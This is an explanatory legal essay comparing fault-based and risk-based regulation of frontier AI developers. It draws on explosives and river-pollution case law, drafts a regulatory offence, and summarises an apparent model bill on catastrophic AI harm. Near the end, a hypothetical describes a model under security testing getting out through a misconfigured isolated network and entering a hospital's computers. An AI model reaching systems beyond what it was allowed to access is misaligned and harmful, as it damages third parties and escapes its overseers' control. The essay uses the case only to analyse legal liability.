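# Regulating AI Developers for Risk Rather Than Fault

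## Where a law can require fault

Risk-based regulation of AI developers imposes duties, costs or limits on a company because of what its models can do, how large it is or what activity it carries on. A company that wants to run a nuclear reactor, for example, needs a licence however good its record. Fault-based regulation takes effect only once somebody has shown that the company behaved wrongly, just as a driver who runs a red light and hits a cyclist pays because she drove carelessly. Governments have long used both, but the balance for AI is still unsettled. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), finds that liability for carelessness is the only kind of injury liability that clearly reaches AI developers in the United States, and he calls the regulation that applies before anybody is hurt anemic. Newer statutes and proposals go further, and lawyers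 disagree about how far they should go.

Much of the disagreement turns on the word "fault", which covers several kinds of conduct and can enter a law at several places.

### The kinds of fault

Fault is blameworthy conduct, and lawyers grade it mainly by what the person had in mind. The *Model Penal Code*, which is not itself law, defines four grades. Open Casebook's *The Model Penal Code's Answer* describes the Code as a model that many American legislatures have adopted in whole or in part. Under the Code, a person acts purposely, or intentionally, when he consciously aims to cause the result. He acts knowingly when he is practically certain that it will follow. He is reckless when he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligent when he should have been aware of such a risk but was not.

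Suppose a warehouse manager leaves dynamite beside a heater. If he does it to collect the insurance money, he intends the fire. If he knows that the heater throws sparks but leaves the dynamite there because moving it is a nuisance, he is reckless. If he never thought to look at the heater, he is at most negligent.

Civil courts use a lower bar for negligence than the Code does. The Code requires a "gross deviation" from the care of a reasonable person. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that in a suit for damages, negligence requires only a failure to take reasonable care. Judges and juries decide what was reasonable from precedent, expert opinion, safety statutes and industry standards. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) stresses, in the context of AI, that American courts look to reasonable practice and not merely to common practice,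 so a whole industry can be negligent even if nobody in it means any harm.

### Paying, punishing and preventing

The same accident can bring a company before several different authorities. In civil liability, known as tort in American and English law, the injured person sues the company for damages. In criminal punishment, the state prosecutes, and a conviction carries a fine or prison along with public condemnation. A regulator can also impose an administrative fine, usually without a criminal trial. Advance regulation imposes duties before any harm occurs, such as licences, safety standards, inspections and reports.

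Under advance regulation, a company that ignores a safety rule can be fined or lose its licence even if it has hurt nobody and owes no damages. Nor does obeying every regulation guarantee that a company will win a lawsuit. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts typically treat compliance as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability, unless a legislature has said otherwise.

The degree of fault a law requires also varies. If a criminal statute does not specify it, the *Model Penal Code* requires the prosecutor to prove at least recklessness. It drops this requirement for minor offences that it calls violations, and for offences in other statutes where the legislature plainly meant to impose absolute liability, which allows conviction on proof of the prohibited act alone. Tort law usually requires negligence. The main exception is strict liability, under which people must pay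 for harm they caused even if they took all reasonable care. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of rubble from a neighbour's blasting and a bite from his pet tiger. The neighbour must pay even if he was careful, because courts class such activities as abnormally dangerous, meaning roughly that they are uncommon and remain highly risky even when done carefully.

### Four points, and a store of explosives

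A law that regulates a risky business can require fault at any of four points. The trigger is the fact that brings a company or activity under the law. The duty is what the company must then do. The breach is whatever counts as failing to do it. The consequence is what follows, which may be compensation, a fine or an order to stop. Explosives are a good example because lawmakers and judges have addressed all four points. The example below combines British regulations with an American court case, so no single firm faces exactly this set of rules.

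A law can require fault in its trigger, the condition that determines whom it covers. *The Explosives Regulations 2014*, which apply in Britain, use a trigger that doesn't depend on fault. Nobody may store explosives without a licence, with exceptions based on the type of explosive, the quantity and the storage time. For example, a person may keep up to 7 kilograms of the more hazardous types for up to 24 hours without a licence, or up to 10 kilograms of shooters' powder with no time limit. A company with a spotless safety record needs a licence just as much as one that has had an accident. A fault-based trigger could instead require licences only from firms with a previous conviction, but that would leave every firm's first accident outside the scheme.

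In the example, anyone who stores explosives at a site must keep a prescribed distance between the store and the buildings that the regulations protect. An inspector can check this with a map and a tape measure, without asking what a sensible operator would have done. The same regulations also contain a quite different duty. *Safety requirements*, a guidance page from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, lists an obligation to take "appropriate measures" to prevent fires and explosions, limit their spread and protect people from them. Whether a measure was appropriate is a matter of judgement, much like the judgement a court makes about negligence.

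*The Explosives Regulations 2014* combine both kinds of duty in a single provision. Large stores must keep a fixed distance, while very small ones, such as those holding no more than 100 grams, are exempt only if the owner meets a standard of care by keeping the explosives in a safe and suitable place "with all due precautions for public safety". The licensing and distance rules also have different thresholds. HSE's *Storing explosives* warns that some stores small or brief enough to need no licence must still respect the distances.

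Suppose the firm stores its explosives too close to a row of houses. Under the provision on distances, the firm "must ensure" the gap, with no reference to state of mind. On that wording, the firm is in breach whether its manager gambled on not being caught, misread the map or relied on a surveyor's honest mistake. The wording alone does not settle what a prosecutor must prove, because a statute or a court may add a due-diligence defence, under which the accused avoids liability by proving that it took all reasonable care.

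For the consequence, consider what happened outside Anchorage before dawn on December 7, 1973. Four young men broke into a magazine holding about 80,000 pounds of explosives, set a charge and fled, apparently to hide an earlier theft. The blast damaged buildings two miles away and more. The nearest building not used for explosives stood almost three-quarters of a mile from the magazine. The magazine itself lay on a tract that the federal government had set aside for storing explosives, and it apparently complied with the federal rules on location. The two companies that leased and ran the magazine argued that this made their use of the land a normal and appropriate one. In the Supreme Court of Alaska's *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund Ins. Co.* (1978), the judges held them liable anyway. (The court's phrase was "absolute liability", but in the civil sense, for which the usual name today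 is strict liability.)

So the two companies had to pay without any finding that they had broken a rule or been careless. There was some evidence of carelessness, since thieves had broken into the companies' magazines at least six times before and the companies knew it. Negligence was one of the property owners' claims, but the court did not have to decide whether better locks would have been reasonable. It reasoned that the companies had created the risk for the benefit of their own business, while the property owners had no connection with that business except the harm it caused them. The court also found that the thieves' actions did not break the chain of causation, because burning down premises to cover a theft is not highly extraordinary.

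Judges elsewhere have drawn the line differently. New Mexico's standard jury instruction, reproduced in NMOneSource's *Explosives; ultrahazardous activities; absolute liability*, makes a person who uses explosives pay for the harm they cause, regardless of care. Its notes exclude storage, for which the claimant must rely on negligence or on nuisance, the law of interference with a neighbour's land. If stored explosives blew up in Anchorage, the person storing them could be liable automatically, while in Albuquerque the claimant might have to prove that they were poorly secured.

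"Regulation without fault" can therefore mean that a firm needs a licence though it has done nothing wrong, that it must keep a fixed distance though a careful person might think a shorter one safe, that it breaks the rule though it did not mean to, or that it pays for a blast though it broke no rule. A law can have some of these features without the others. Legislators could choose which AI developers to regulate by the size of their models, require them all to publish safety plans, and still leave injured people to prove negligence. They could also impose no advance duties and make developers pay for every catastrophe they cause. Both laws would be "no-fault" in some sense, but a good objection to one may not apply to the other.

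### Picking out the frontier developers

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, though each statute defines the category differently. These are foundation models, which developers train first on enormous bodies of data, including much of the text on the internet, and then improve with further training. Unlike a narrow model, which might only drive a car or only diagnose a disease, a foundation model can write software, answer customers and carry out its own plans on a computer. Ramakrishnan counts only a handful of frontier developers, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Official names for the models vary. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that an American executive order (since revoked) used the term "dual-use foundation models", while the European Union's AI Act uses "general-purpose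 AI models with systemic risk". The drafters of both were trying to identify the most advanced systems, though the terms are not synonyms.

To write such a category into law, drafters need something they can measure. They have often chosen training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives three reasons. For a given type of model, compute correlates strongly with capability. It is also fairly easy to define and verify. And because the largest training runs are so expensive, a high threshold automatically spares small developers. Compute could also let a regulator identify a powerful model before anyone had used it. Big runs consume scarce chips and electricity, which officials can track, and researchers have found regularities, known as scaling laws,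 that roughly predict a model's abilities from the resources put into it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) sets out this argument but also questions how long compute will remain so good a guide.

Compute is only a way of measuring, and the rule that uses it can target capability, concentration or activity. Capability is what a model can do, such as help somebody build a biological weapon. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have a federal body define frontier models by the capabilities that bear on such risks. Concentration is how much depends on one company, as with a large bank whose failure or misconduct would hurt many people at once. Activity is what the company does, such as storing dynamite, releasing a model or using one to screen job applicants.

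In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that statutes for frontier AI should cover large developers as companies, rather than particular models or their uses. A compute threshold blurs these categories because it is a proxy for both a model's capability and company size, since only rich companies can afford the biggest training runs.

### Too late, or too harsh

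People who would regulate developers before any fault is found worry that it may be found too late, or never. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), an advocacy group's summary of its own model legislation, claims that a single failure of a powerful model could do more damage than any victim, insurer or business using the model could absorb. Whether or not that forecast is right, a company cannot pay out more than it has, so the threat of damages gives it no financial reason to guard against harms beyond that sum. Lawsuits can also take years or even decades to go from filing to final judgment, as Van der Merwe and colleagues point out.

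Fault is also hard to prove. If a thief uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Even a victim who knows which model was involved must show what the developer did wrong, and the company probably holds most of the evidence. Some victims may still be able to prove negligence. Ramakrishnan thinks that in egregious cases, such as when a chatbot encourages a child's suicide, the family will probably find enough evidence to reach a jury. He worries about the expense and uncertainty of getting that far, which lower the value of settlements and may deter some people from suing.

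These difficulties need different remedies. Strict liability removes the dispute over whether the developer took reasonable care, which AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* lists as an advantage. But claimants must still show that the developer's model caused their harm, and a company without money still can't compensate them. If the concern is a disaster too large to compensate, the law has to impose a duty that applies beforehand. Ramakrishnan also concludes that advance regulation is urgently needed, although he defends negligence as the main basis for lawsuits. He argues that the prospect of being sued discourages developers from investigating and disclosing what their models might do, and that no change to the liability rules will adequately fix this.

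The opposing worry, that the law will burden people who did nothing wrong, is partly about justice and partly about waste. The objection about justice is strongest in criminal law, where conviction marks a person as a wrongdoer. It is much weaker when a court is deciding who pays for a ruined house, because the householder is blameless too and somebody must bear the loss. That reasoning lay behind the decision in Alaska, but it cannot justify sending a careful manager to prison, because prison does not compensate the householder.

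The complaint of waste is harder to dismiss. A model that finds flaws in software helps thousands of companies repair their systems, and most of that benefit goes to people who never pay the developer, but the model may also help a thief. If the developer must pay for all the harm but collects only a fraction of the benefit, it may withhold a model that would have done more good than harm. Ramakrishnan makes this a central argument for negligence, under which a court can consider those wider benefits when it decides what care was reasonable. AI Frontiers adds that judges without technical expertise could end up steering a technology that nobody yet fully understands. That concern is fair, but it applies at least as much to negligence as to strict liability, because only negligence requires a court to decide how a careful developer would have behaved.

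Advance duties can also be wasteful, since a firm that would have been safe anyway must still buy the extra land around its store. But requiring a licence doesn't imply that a firm has done anything wrong, and a firm that objects has to argue about the cost of the licence rather than defend its own conduct.

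## River pollution and regulatory offences

Convicting a company that took every reasonable care is harder to justify than requiring it to hold a licence, because a conviction implies wrongdoing. For more than a century, legislatures have nevertheless created, and courts have enforced, regulatory offences that allow such convictions. These offences protect public welfare, and a prosecutor can usually prove them without showing intent or negligence. If a dairy sells contaminated milk, for example, the prosecutor may have to prove only the sale and the contamination.

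Courts in Canada and England have disagreed about whether a dairy should escape liability for contaminated milk if it did everything it reasonably could to keep the milk clean. Some of their leading cases concern polluted rivers. One of these, in which a stranger opened the tap on an oil tank, also bears on whether AI developers should be held responsible when other people misuse their models.

### A rubbish tip in Ontario

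In 1970 the city of Sault Ste. Marie, Ontario, hired Cherokee Disposal to get rid of all its refuse. Cherokee buried the freshwater springs that had once covered its site beside Cannon Creek under fill and piled rubbish on top, until a steep mound came within twenty feet of the creek and polluted it. A court convicted Cherokee. Prosecutors then charged the city under a statute that made it an offence to discharge polluting material into a watercourse, or to cause or permit somebody else to do so. The maximum penalty was a $5,000 fine for a first offence, and a $10,000 fine and a year in prison for a repeat offence.

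The first judge acquitted the city because Cherokee ran the tip. A second judge convicted it, a third court threw out the conviction, and a fourth ordered a new trial. When the case reached the Supreme Court of Canada as *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie (City)* (1978), the main question was what a prosecutor had to prove about the city's state of mind. Many earlier judges had recognised only two kinds of offence, one in which the prosecutor had to prove a guilty mind and one in which the accused was guilty however careful it had been. Justice Brian Dickson, writing for the whole court, recognised a third kind between these two.

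| Kind of offence | What the prosecutor must prove | How the accused can still escape |
|---|---|---|
| True crime | The prohibited act, and intention, knowledge or recklessness | By raising a reasonable doubt about either |
| Offence with a due-diligence defence | The prohibited act only | By proving that it took all reasonable care, or that it reasonably believed in facts that would have made the act innocent |
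| Absolute liability | The prohibited act only | Only by disputing the act itself, since care is no defence |

The prosecutor must prove the act beyond reasonable doubt, but the accused need only show that it more likely than not took care. Dickson called this middle kind of offence "strict liability". The name is confusing because English lawyers also use it for offences where having taken care is no defence.

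He made the middle kind the default for public welfare offences. A judge should require a guilty mind only if the statute contains a word such as "wilfully" or "knowingly", and should impose absolute liability only if the legislature made clear that it intended to. Most Canadian regulatory offences now allow a due diligence defence, according to *Due Diligence in Environmental Offences*.

Dickson was not persuaded by two arguments for absolute liability. Its defenders had argued that companies take more care when they know no excuse will save them. He saw no evidence of this, and he doubted that a company already taking every reasonable precaution would add others that could not help it in court. Defenders had also argued that courts facing thousands of petty cases cannot look into everybody's state of mind. Dickson answered that absolute liability would save judges little time, since they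 hear the same evidence of care when they choose the sentence.

One reply to his point about precautions is that a company that cannot avoid fines by being careful can still reduce them by doing less of the risky activity, or by inventing precautions that nobody yet considers reasonable to demand. But a fine has this effect only if it is large, and the larger the fine, the harder it is to defend imposing it on a company that did nothing wrong.

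Dickson put the burden of proving care on the accused because the accused usually has the evidence. An inspector can take a sample from a creek, but only the company knows whether it trained its staff or ignored a complaint. Dickson thought this was particularly true when the polluter was a large and complex corporation.

He explained that an employer establishes the defence by showing that it set up a proper system to prevent the offence and took reasonable steps to make the system work. A court should look at the care taken by the people who direct the corporation, so one labourer's lapse does not by itself defeat the defence. Good written instructions are not enough if nobody follows them.

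Dickson also explained that a city could be guilty of pollution from a tip it did not run if it was in a position to control what happened there. A householder who pays for rubbish collection does not cause or permit the pollution if the collector dumps the rubbish in a river, but a large corporation probably does if it hands its industrial waste to a small, inexperienced local contractor who does the same. A city can supervise its contractors and make by-laws, so it cannot avoid responsibility by hiring somebody else. The court sent the case back for a new trial because nobody at the earlier hearings had considered whether Sault Ste. Marie took reasonable care.

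### The stranger at the tap

English judges were less forgiving. In *Alphacell v Woodward* (1972), a paper manufacturer kept dirty water in tanks beside a river and used pumps to stop them from overflowing. Brambles and leaves clogged the pumps, and the dirty water spilled into the river. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld the company's conviction for causing pollution, although nobody had proved that it knew of the overflow or had been negligent. Lord Salmon, one of the judges, warned that much pollution would go unpunished if prosecutors had to prove negligence.

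In the next important case, the House of Lords' *Empress Car Company (Abertillery) Ltd v National Rivers Authority* (1998), the company kept a diesel tank in a Welsh yard that drained straight into a river. A low wall surrounded the tank to catch spills, but the company had bypassed it by running a pipe from the tank to a drum outside, apparently because it was easier to draw oil from there. The tap had no lock. In March 1995 an unknown third party opened it, and the entire contents of the tank ran through the drum and the yard into the river.

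Nobody found out who opened the tap. The company had local enemies, and a public inquiry into a disputed footpath was due to open the next day. The company argued that if a stranger had opened the tap, the stranger had caused the pollution. A court had accepted a similar argument five years earlier in *National Rivers Authority v Wright Engineering Co Ltd* (1993), where vandals had emptied an oil tank.

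The judges in *Empress* rejected it. The Estates Gazette's *Empress Car Co (Abertillery) Ltd v National Rivers Authority* reports that they also overruled the earlier decision. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that an event can have more than one cause. The prosecutor had to identify something the company had done, and keeping a tank full of oil was enough. The court then had to decide whether the stranger's act was a normal fact of life or something extraordinary. If it was ordinary, the company had still caused the pollution, even if it could not have foreseen that this would happen to its own tank, and only an extraordinary act or event could clear the company of liability.

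Empress had been careless. The trial court found that it should have foreseen interference and had failed to fit a proper lock. But the offence did not depend on that finding, and later cases show how widely it could apply to defendants who had not been careless.

In *Express Ltd. (t/a Express Dairies Distribution) v Environment Agency* (High Court, 2003), a tyre burst on a milk tanker on the M5 motorway. The debris started a chain of breakages that sheared off a pipe, and about 4,000 litres of milk escaped. The driver pulled onto the hard shoulder, where the milk ran down two drains into a brook. The company had maintained the trailer properly and fitted a valve that went beyond the official standard. Magistrates nevertheless fined it £5,000 and ordered it to pay more than £6,000 in costs.

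On appeal, Lady Justice Hale agreed that the company had caused the pollution, because burst tyres are an ordinary occurrence. The extra valve made no difference, but a narrow statutory defence for emergencies helped the company, since the driver had presumably pulled over to avoid danger to life. She quashed the conviction unless the Environment Agency chose to reopen the other parts of that defence.

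### From oil to misuse

If a legislature made it an offence for an AI developer to "cause" certain kinds of harm, and the courts read the word as Lord Hoffmann did, running a chatbot would count as doing something, just as keeping a tank did. If a fraudster then used the chatbot to write convincing letters from a bank, the developer would probably have caused the harm too, even if it could not have predicted this particular fraud, because criminal misuse of a useful tool is not extraordinary. If a foreign intelligence service broke into the developer's offices, stole the model and used it against a power station, a court might find those events extraordinary and decide that the developer had not caused the harm.

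This would be a very broad offence. Any popular model will have some dishonest users, so a developer could be guilty almost from the day of release.

According to the online case summary *Empress Car Company (Abertillery) Ltd v National Rivers Authority*, Lord Hoffmann held that the cause of an event depends on the purpose of the rule a court is applying. He therefore did not mean his test to apply everywhere. The river pollution statute was meant to make people keep dangerous liquids from escaping, so it made sense to hold the tank's owner responsible even for a vandal's act.

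Some judges extended the test anyway. In *Regina v Finlay* (2003), where a woman had died after injecting drugs, the Court of Appeal relied on *Empress* to hold that her own act was only one of the circumstances for the jury to consider. The House of Lords ended this approach in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007). Simon Kennedy had prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to a friend, who injected himself and died. The judges quashed Kennedy's conviction for manslaughter and held that such a supplier is "never" guilty of manslaughter if the user is a fully informed and responsible adult, as the Court of Appeal recounted in *Keen, R. v* (2008).

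Cherkassky, in *Kennedy and Unlawful Act Manslaughter*, explains that Lord Bingham distinguished *Empress* because it concerned pollution offences, a wholly different context. She accepts the result in *Kennedy* but criticises the reasoning. She argues that anyone who hands over a loaded syringe can foresee an injection, and that in other cases a foreseeable reaction had not broken the chain of causation.

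For ordinary crimes, a free, deliberate and informed act by someone else usually relieves the supplier of responsibility for the result. A developer whose customer commits fraud therefore has a strong argument that the fraud is the customer's crime alone. A legislature that wants the rule in *Empress* to apply to AI should write it into the statute.

An AI agent that carries out an attack itself is a harder case. Lord Bingham accepted that two people might act together to give an injection, and the Court of Appeal later discussed a man who held the needle against his friend's vein while, on the man's account, the friend pressed the plunger. A developer whose computers are running the attack may be closer to that man than to Kennedy, who handed over the syringe. Horder (2024), in *Control over land and criminal pollution*, proposes that *Empress* makes more sense as a case about control. Control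 seems a better guide for AI than whether the misuse was ordinary, because a developer can cut off a customer who uses a model on the developer's servers but cannot recall a downloaded copy.

### American executives and their warehouses

American courts developed their own regulatory offences, and their most distinctive contribution concerns executives rather than companies. The law professor Francis Sayre gave these offences their usual name in *Public Welfare Offenses* (1933). As the Supreme Court of Canada later noted, he thought it sound to convict people regardless of fault where the penalty was slight, such as a maximum fine of $25. If prison was possible, he wanted the accused to be allowed to prove that the violation was not their fault.

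The US Supreme Court had already gone further in *United States v. Balint* (1922), holding that people accused of selling opium and cocaine products without the required form could be guilty even if they did not know what the drugs were. The Court reasoned that Congress had preferred to risk injustice to an innocent seller rather than expose innocent buyers to danger. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Court extended the principle to individuals within a company. It upheld the conviction of the president of a drug distributor that had shipped mislabelled and substandard medicine, although there was no evidence that he knew about the shipments.

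In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, after government inspectors found rats in its Baltimore warehouse. Park, who was fined $250, said that he had delegated the matter to dependable people. The Court held him responsible because he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and had not done so. An executive could defend himself by showing that he had been powerless to prevent it.

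The same court refused to extend this approach to more serious accusations. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), a man had collected rusting bomb casings from an Air Force range, believing that the government had abandoned them, and sold them as scrap. The court reversed his conviction for taking government property because theft is an old crime that carries a stigma and has always required a guilty mind. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), it held that a man with an unregistered machine gun was guilty only if he knew that the gun could fire automatically, partly because the offence carried a possible sentence of ten years. In both cases the court was interpreting a particular statute, so Congress could still write a harsher rule if it did so clearly.

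### Prison, and who must prove what

Canadian judges went further and made fault a constitutional requirement wherever prison is possible. A British Columbia law imposed at least seven days in prison for driving while suspended, even if the driver did not know about the suspension. In *Re B.C. Motor Vehicle Act* (1985), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a legislature may not combine absolute liability with imprisonment. A company cannot go to prison, so this limit mainly protects people like Park.

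The due-diligence defence was still open to challenge because it required the accused to prove that it had been careful. A court might therefore convict somebody who was probably innocent but could not prove it. The Ontario Court of Appeal accepted this objection in a case against the construction company Ellis-Don, concluding that the reversed burden violates the presumption of innocence (Kehoe, *Ellis Don and Strict Liability for Provincial Offences*).

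The Supreme Court of Canada disagreed in *R. v. Wholesale Travel Group* (1991), a case about a travel agency that advertised holidays at "wholesale prices". The court held by five votes to four that the accused may have to prove its own care, largely because it had chosen to enter a regulated business and was best placed to show what it had done. But the court struck down a further condition, which denied the defence to advertisers that had not promptly published a correction, because a firm could then be guilty even if it had taken all reasonable care.

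European human-rights law is more permissive. In *Salabiaku v France* (1988), a man collected a trunk at a Paris airport that turned out to contain cannabis, and French customs law presumed that anyone in possession of smuggled goods was responsible for them. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation. It held that governments may punish an act without proof of intent or negligence, but must keep presumptions of guilt within reasonable limits and leave the accused some means of defence. In the milk case, Express Dairies' barrister accepted before the High Court that European law allows such offences, but argued that they must be proportionate to a legitimate aim.

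An AI offence that carried only a fine and allowed a due-diligence defence would therefore probably survive a legal challenge in Canada and Europe, though it could still be unfair.

### Convicting people who did nothing wrong

The philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968) that the state should punish people only if they had the capacity and a fair opportunity to obey the law. People who have this opportunity can plan their lives to avoid prosecution. Under absolute liability, someone can take every precaution and still be prosecuted because a pump clogged.

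Other critics focus on what a conviction means. Antony Duff's *Answering for Crime* (2007) treats the criminal trial as a way of calling people to answer for public wrongs. A conviction then condemns the accused, and the condemnation is false if he did nothing wrong. Andrew Simester, in *Is Strict Liability Always Wrong?* (2005), compares this false condemnation to defamation, but he is much less troubled by regulatory offences that carry no real stigma. Andrew Ashworth worries about the effect on the rest of the criminal law. His *Is the Criminal Law a Lost Cause?* (2000) objects to the mass of minor offences that require no fault. If courts convict careful dairies along with fraudsters, the public has less reason to think badly of anyone with a conviction.

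One common reply is that the firm chose a regulated trade. This argument is fairly convincing for a company such as an AI developer. It entered the business for profit, it could read the rules first and stay out if it disliked them, and it can build expected fines into its prices. A safety manager at the same company has chosen much less. She took a job, probably without negotiating over the precautions, and she receives a salary rather than the profits. The argument is stronger for the company's president because he can change the precautions, which was the Supreme Court's reason for holding Park responsible.

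A better reply is that the accused knows what it did and the prosecutor doesn't. I find this convincing where a company has the records, but it justifies only reversing the burden of proof, not convicting a company that has opened its files and proved that it took care. Duff's own account is compatible with this compromise, because it is fair to ask somebody who has done apparent harm to explain himself if a good explanation leads to an acquittal. The argument is weaker for a manager, because if she has left the company, her former employer has her emails and may be glad to let her take the blame.

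Large fines weaken the claim that regulatory offences bring fines rather than stigma, which was plausible when the fine was $25. In 1996 the oil tanker *Sea Empress* ran aground at the Welsh port of Milford Haven and spilled about 72,000 tonnes of crude oil. The port authority had supplied the pilot who was guiding the ship. *Milford Port Authority* (2000) records that it pleaded guilty only because the offence left it no defence, and that it did not accept any fault. The trial judge fined it £4 million, which the Court of Appeal reduced to £750,000. Most people who read about a fine of that size would assume that the port had done something badly wrong.

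A company has no feelings, but when it is convicted its shareholders lose money and its staff may lose their jobs. A convicted manager bears the conviction personally, and it may count against her in every later job application. If regulatory convictions carry no stigma, it is hard to see why the state needs the criminal law for these offences, since an administrative fine would take the same money without labelling anyone a criminal.

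These arguments support different rules for companies and for people. It is fair to make a company prove that it took care, but unfair to convict it if it does, except perhaps where the penalty is trivial. A court should convict an individual manager only if the prosecutor proves that she was personally at fault.

### Whom inspectors prosecute

Defenders of absolute liability sometimes answer that this injustice is rare because inspectors do not bother to prosecute careful firms. The British evidence mostly supports them, although it is old. W. G. Carson, in *White-Collar Crime and the Enforcement of Factory Legislation* (1970), examined factory inspectors' files on 200 firms in south-east England between 1961 and 1966. The inspectors recorded about 3,800 breaches of safety laws. They chose to prosecute in only about 1.5 per cent of their enforcement decisions, and usually wrote to the firm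 to say what needed fixing.

Carson found that inspectors thought about blame even though the law did not require it. They tended to save prosecution for firms that had ignored earlier warnings or broken the rules blatantly. In *Environment and Enforcement* (1984), Keith Hawkins reported much the same about water pollution officers. Genevra Richardson reviewed the research in *Strict Liability for Regulatory Crime* (1987) and also concluded that agencies generally prosecute when they see some fault. Inspectors still valued offences that were easy to prove, because the threat of certain conviction helped them persuade firms to make repairs.

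These studies show what inspectors believed about the firms, and the inspectors may have been wrong. A polite owner could have looked more careful than a rude one. If an official decides in private who is blameworthy, the accused has no chance to dispute the decision, which is a good reason to let a court decide instead.

I also doubt that the pattern would hold for frontier AI. Factory inspectors dealt with thousands of unguarded machines, and nobody outside the factory noticed when they chose not to prosecute. An AI regulator would oversee a handful of famous companies, and a serious accident at any of them would be international news. Milford Haven, where the authorities prosecuted a port that denied any fault, is the better comparison. A legislature that relied on the regulator's restraint to protect careful developers would take a considerable risk.

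### A draft offence for an AI developer

The cases suggest how a legislature could write a regulatory offence for AI. The example below concerns a model that breaks into somebody else's computers, a harm that a court can identify without deciding what a sensible developer would have done.

1. A frontier developer commits an offence if a covered model that it is training, testing or running gains access to a computer system without the permission of the system's owner.
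2. The prosecutor need not prove that the developer intended or foresaw the access, or that it was careless.
3. If another person deliberately directed the model to gain access, the developer commits the offence only if it had the practical ability to stop the model at the time.
4. The developer has a defence if it proves that, more likely than not, it took all reasonable care to prevent the access. It must show that it had a proper system of precautions and took reasonable steps to make the system work.
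5. The only penalty is a fine.

A "covered model" could be any model trained with more than a stated amount of computing power, and a "frontier developer" could be the company that trained it. The rules therefore apply to a developer whether or not it is at fault, and breaching them does not require fault either. Fault matters only in the defence, where the developer has to prove it was not at fault.

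The third clause replaces Lord Hoffmann's test of whether an event was ordinary with a test of whether the developer controlled the model. If a criminal uses a model on the developer's own servers, the developer must show that it took reasonable care to detect and stop him, but it commits no offence if he downloaded the model and runs it at home. A developer could therefore escape the offence by letting everybody download its models, so the legislature would need a separate rule on when developers may do so.

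The draft does not cover individuals. A second offence could cover executives who knew that the precautions were failing or consciously disregarded the risk, and the prosecutor should have to prove that state of mind. The fine also does not compensate the owner of the damaged computers, who would still need to bring a civil claim.

Suppose a developer is testing whether a model can find security flaws. It runs the model on a network that is meant to have no internet connection, but somebody has misconfigured the network. The model reaches the internet and enters a hospital's computers. The prosecutor proves the entry, perhaps from the hospital's records, and the developer then has to prove that it took care.

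The developer would need records from before the accident showing what it thought the model could do, who approved the test, and how its engineers checked that the network was closed. Logs could show whether anybody was watching the test, if an alarm went off, and how long it took to shut the model down. The developer should also produce evidence about earlier near misses, because a system that failed in the spring and stayed unrepaired until the summer was not a proper one. If an outside firm ran the test, the developer would have to show how it chose and supervised that firm, because, like the city in Ontario, it could not get rid of its duty by contract.

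The defence should probably succeed if the escape depended on an unknown flaw in widely trusted software, and the developer had tested the barrier and cut the connection within minutes. It should fail if an engineer had reported the faulty connection a week earlier and a director had delayed the repair to meet a launch date.

Many cases would fall between these, and judges would have few settled standards for deciding them. Industry practice would be some guide but, as in negligence claims, not a conclusive one. A regulator could help by publishing standards in advance, and courts could treat compliance with them as evidence of care but not as a complete defence.

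The reversed burden would also give developers a reason to investigate their models. In Ramakrishnan's view, the threat of lawsuits discourages them from doing so, but under this draft a developer that had not investigated would have little evidence with which to defend itself. Developers might still worry that the hospital's lawyers would use records of an investigation in a claim for damages, so the offence would weaken the incentive to stay ignorant but not remove it.

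## A model bill for catastrophic AI harm

If the hospital whose computers the model entered sued for its losses, it would ordinarily have to prove that the developer was careless. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, would remove that requirement for the worst accidents, so a developer whose model caused a catastrophe would have to pay for it however careful the developer had been. The Institute published the bill in July 2026 as a template for American states, with the state's name, the computing threshold and the starting date in brackets so that each legislature can supply its own.

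### Who would pay, and for what

The bill covers a company that has carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations and that develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. A frontier model is one that can work in at least two areas of human thought, such as language and planning, and is capable of causing a catastrophe. The computing threshold therefore applies to the company, not the model. The Future of Life Institute's own summary slightly misstates this by describing the covered models as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Under the bill, a company that once crossed the threshold is also liable for its smaller models if they are dangerous enough, while a rival that builds an equally dangerous model with less computing power is not liable.

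The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, more than $1 billion of property damage, or "significant disruption" of critical infrastructure such as a power grid. It does not specify how long a power outage must last to count as significant.

A developer also reaches the threshold if its models together cause 100 deaths over any twelve months, even in separate events. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users might do so through suicides and mistaken medical answers, without any single event that people would call a catastrophe. The relatives of one dead patient could use the bill only if they could show that the same company's models had caused at least 99 other deaths within a year.

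Several companies may have helped develop the same model. The bill makes every frontier developer in this "chain of development" liable for the whole loss. Victims can collect the full amount from whichever company can pay, and that company can then recover a share from the others according to what each contributed. Only frontier developers belong to the chain, so a start-up that strips the safeguards from a large company's model and sells the result to criminals owes nothing under the bill, even though the large company may be liable for the whole loss.

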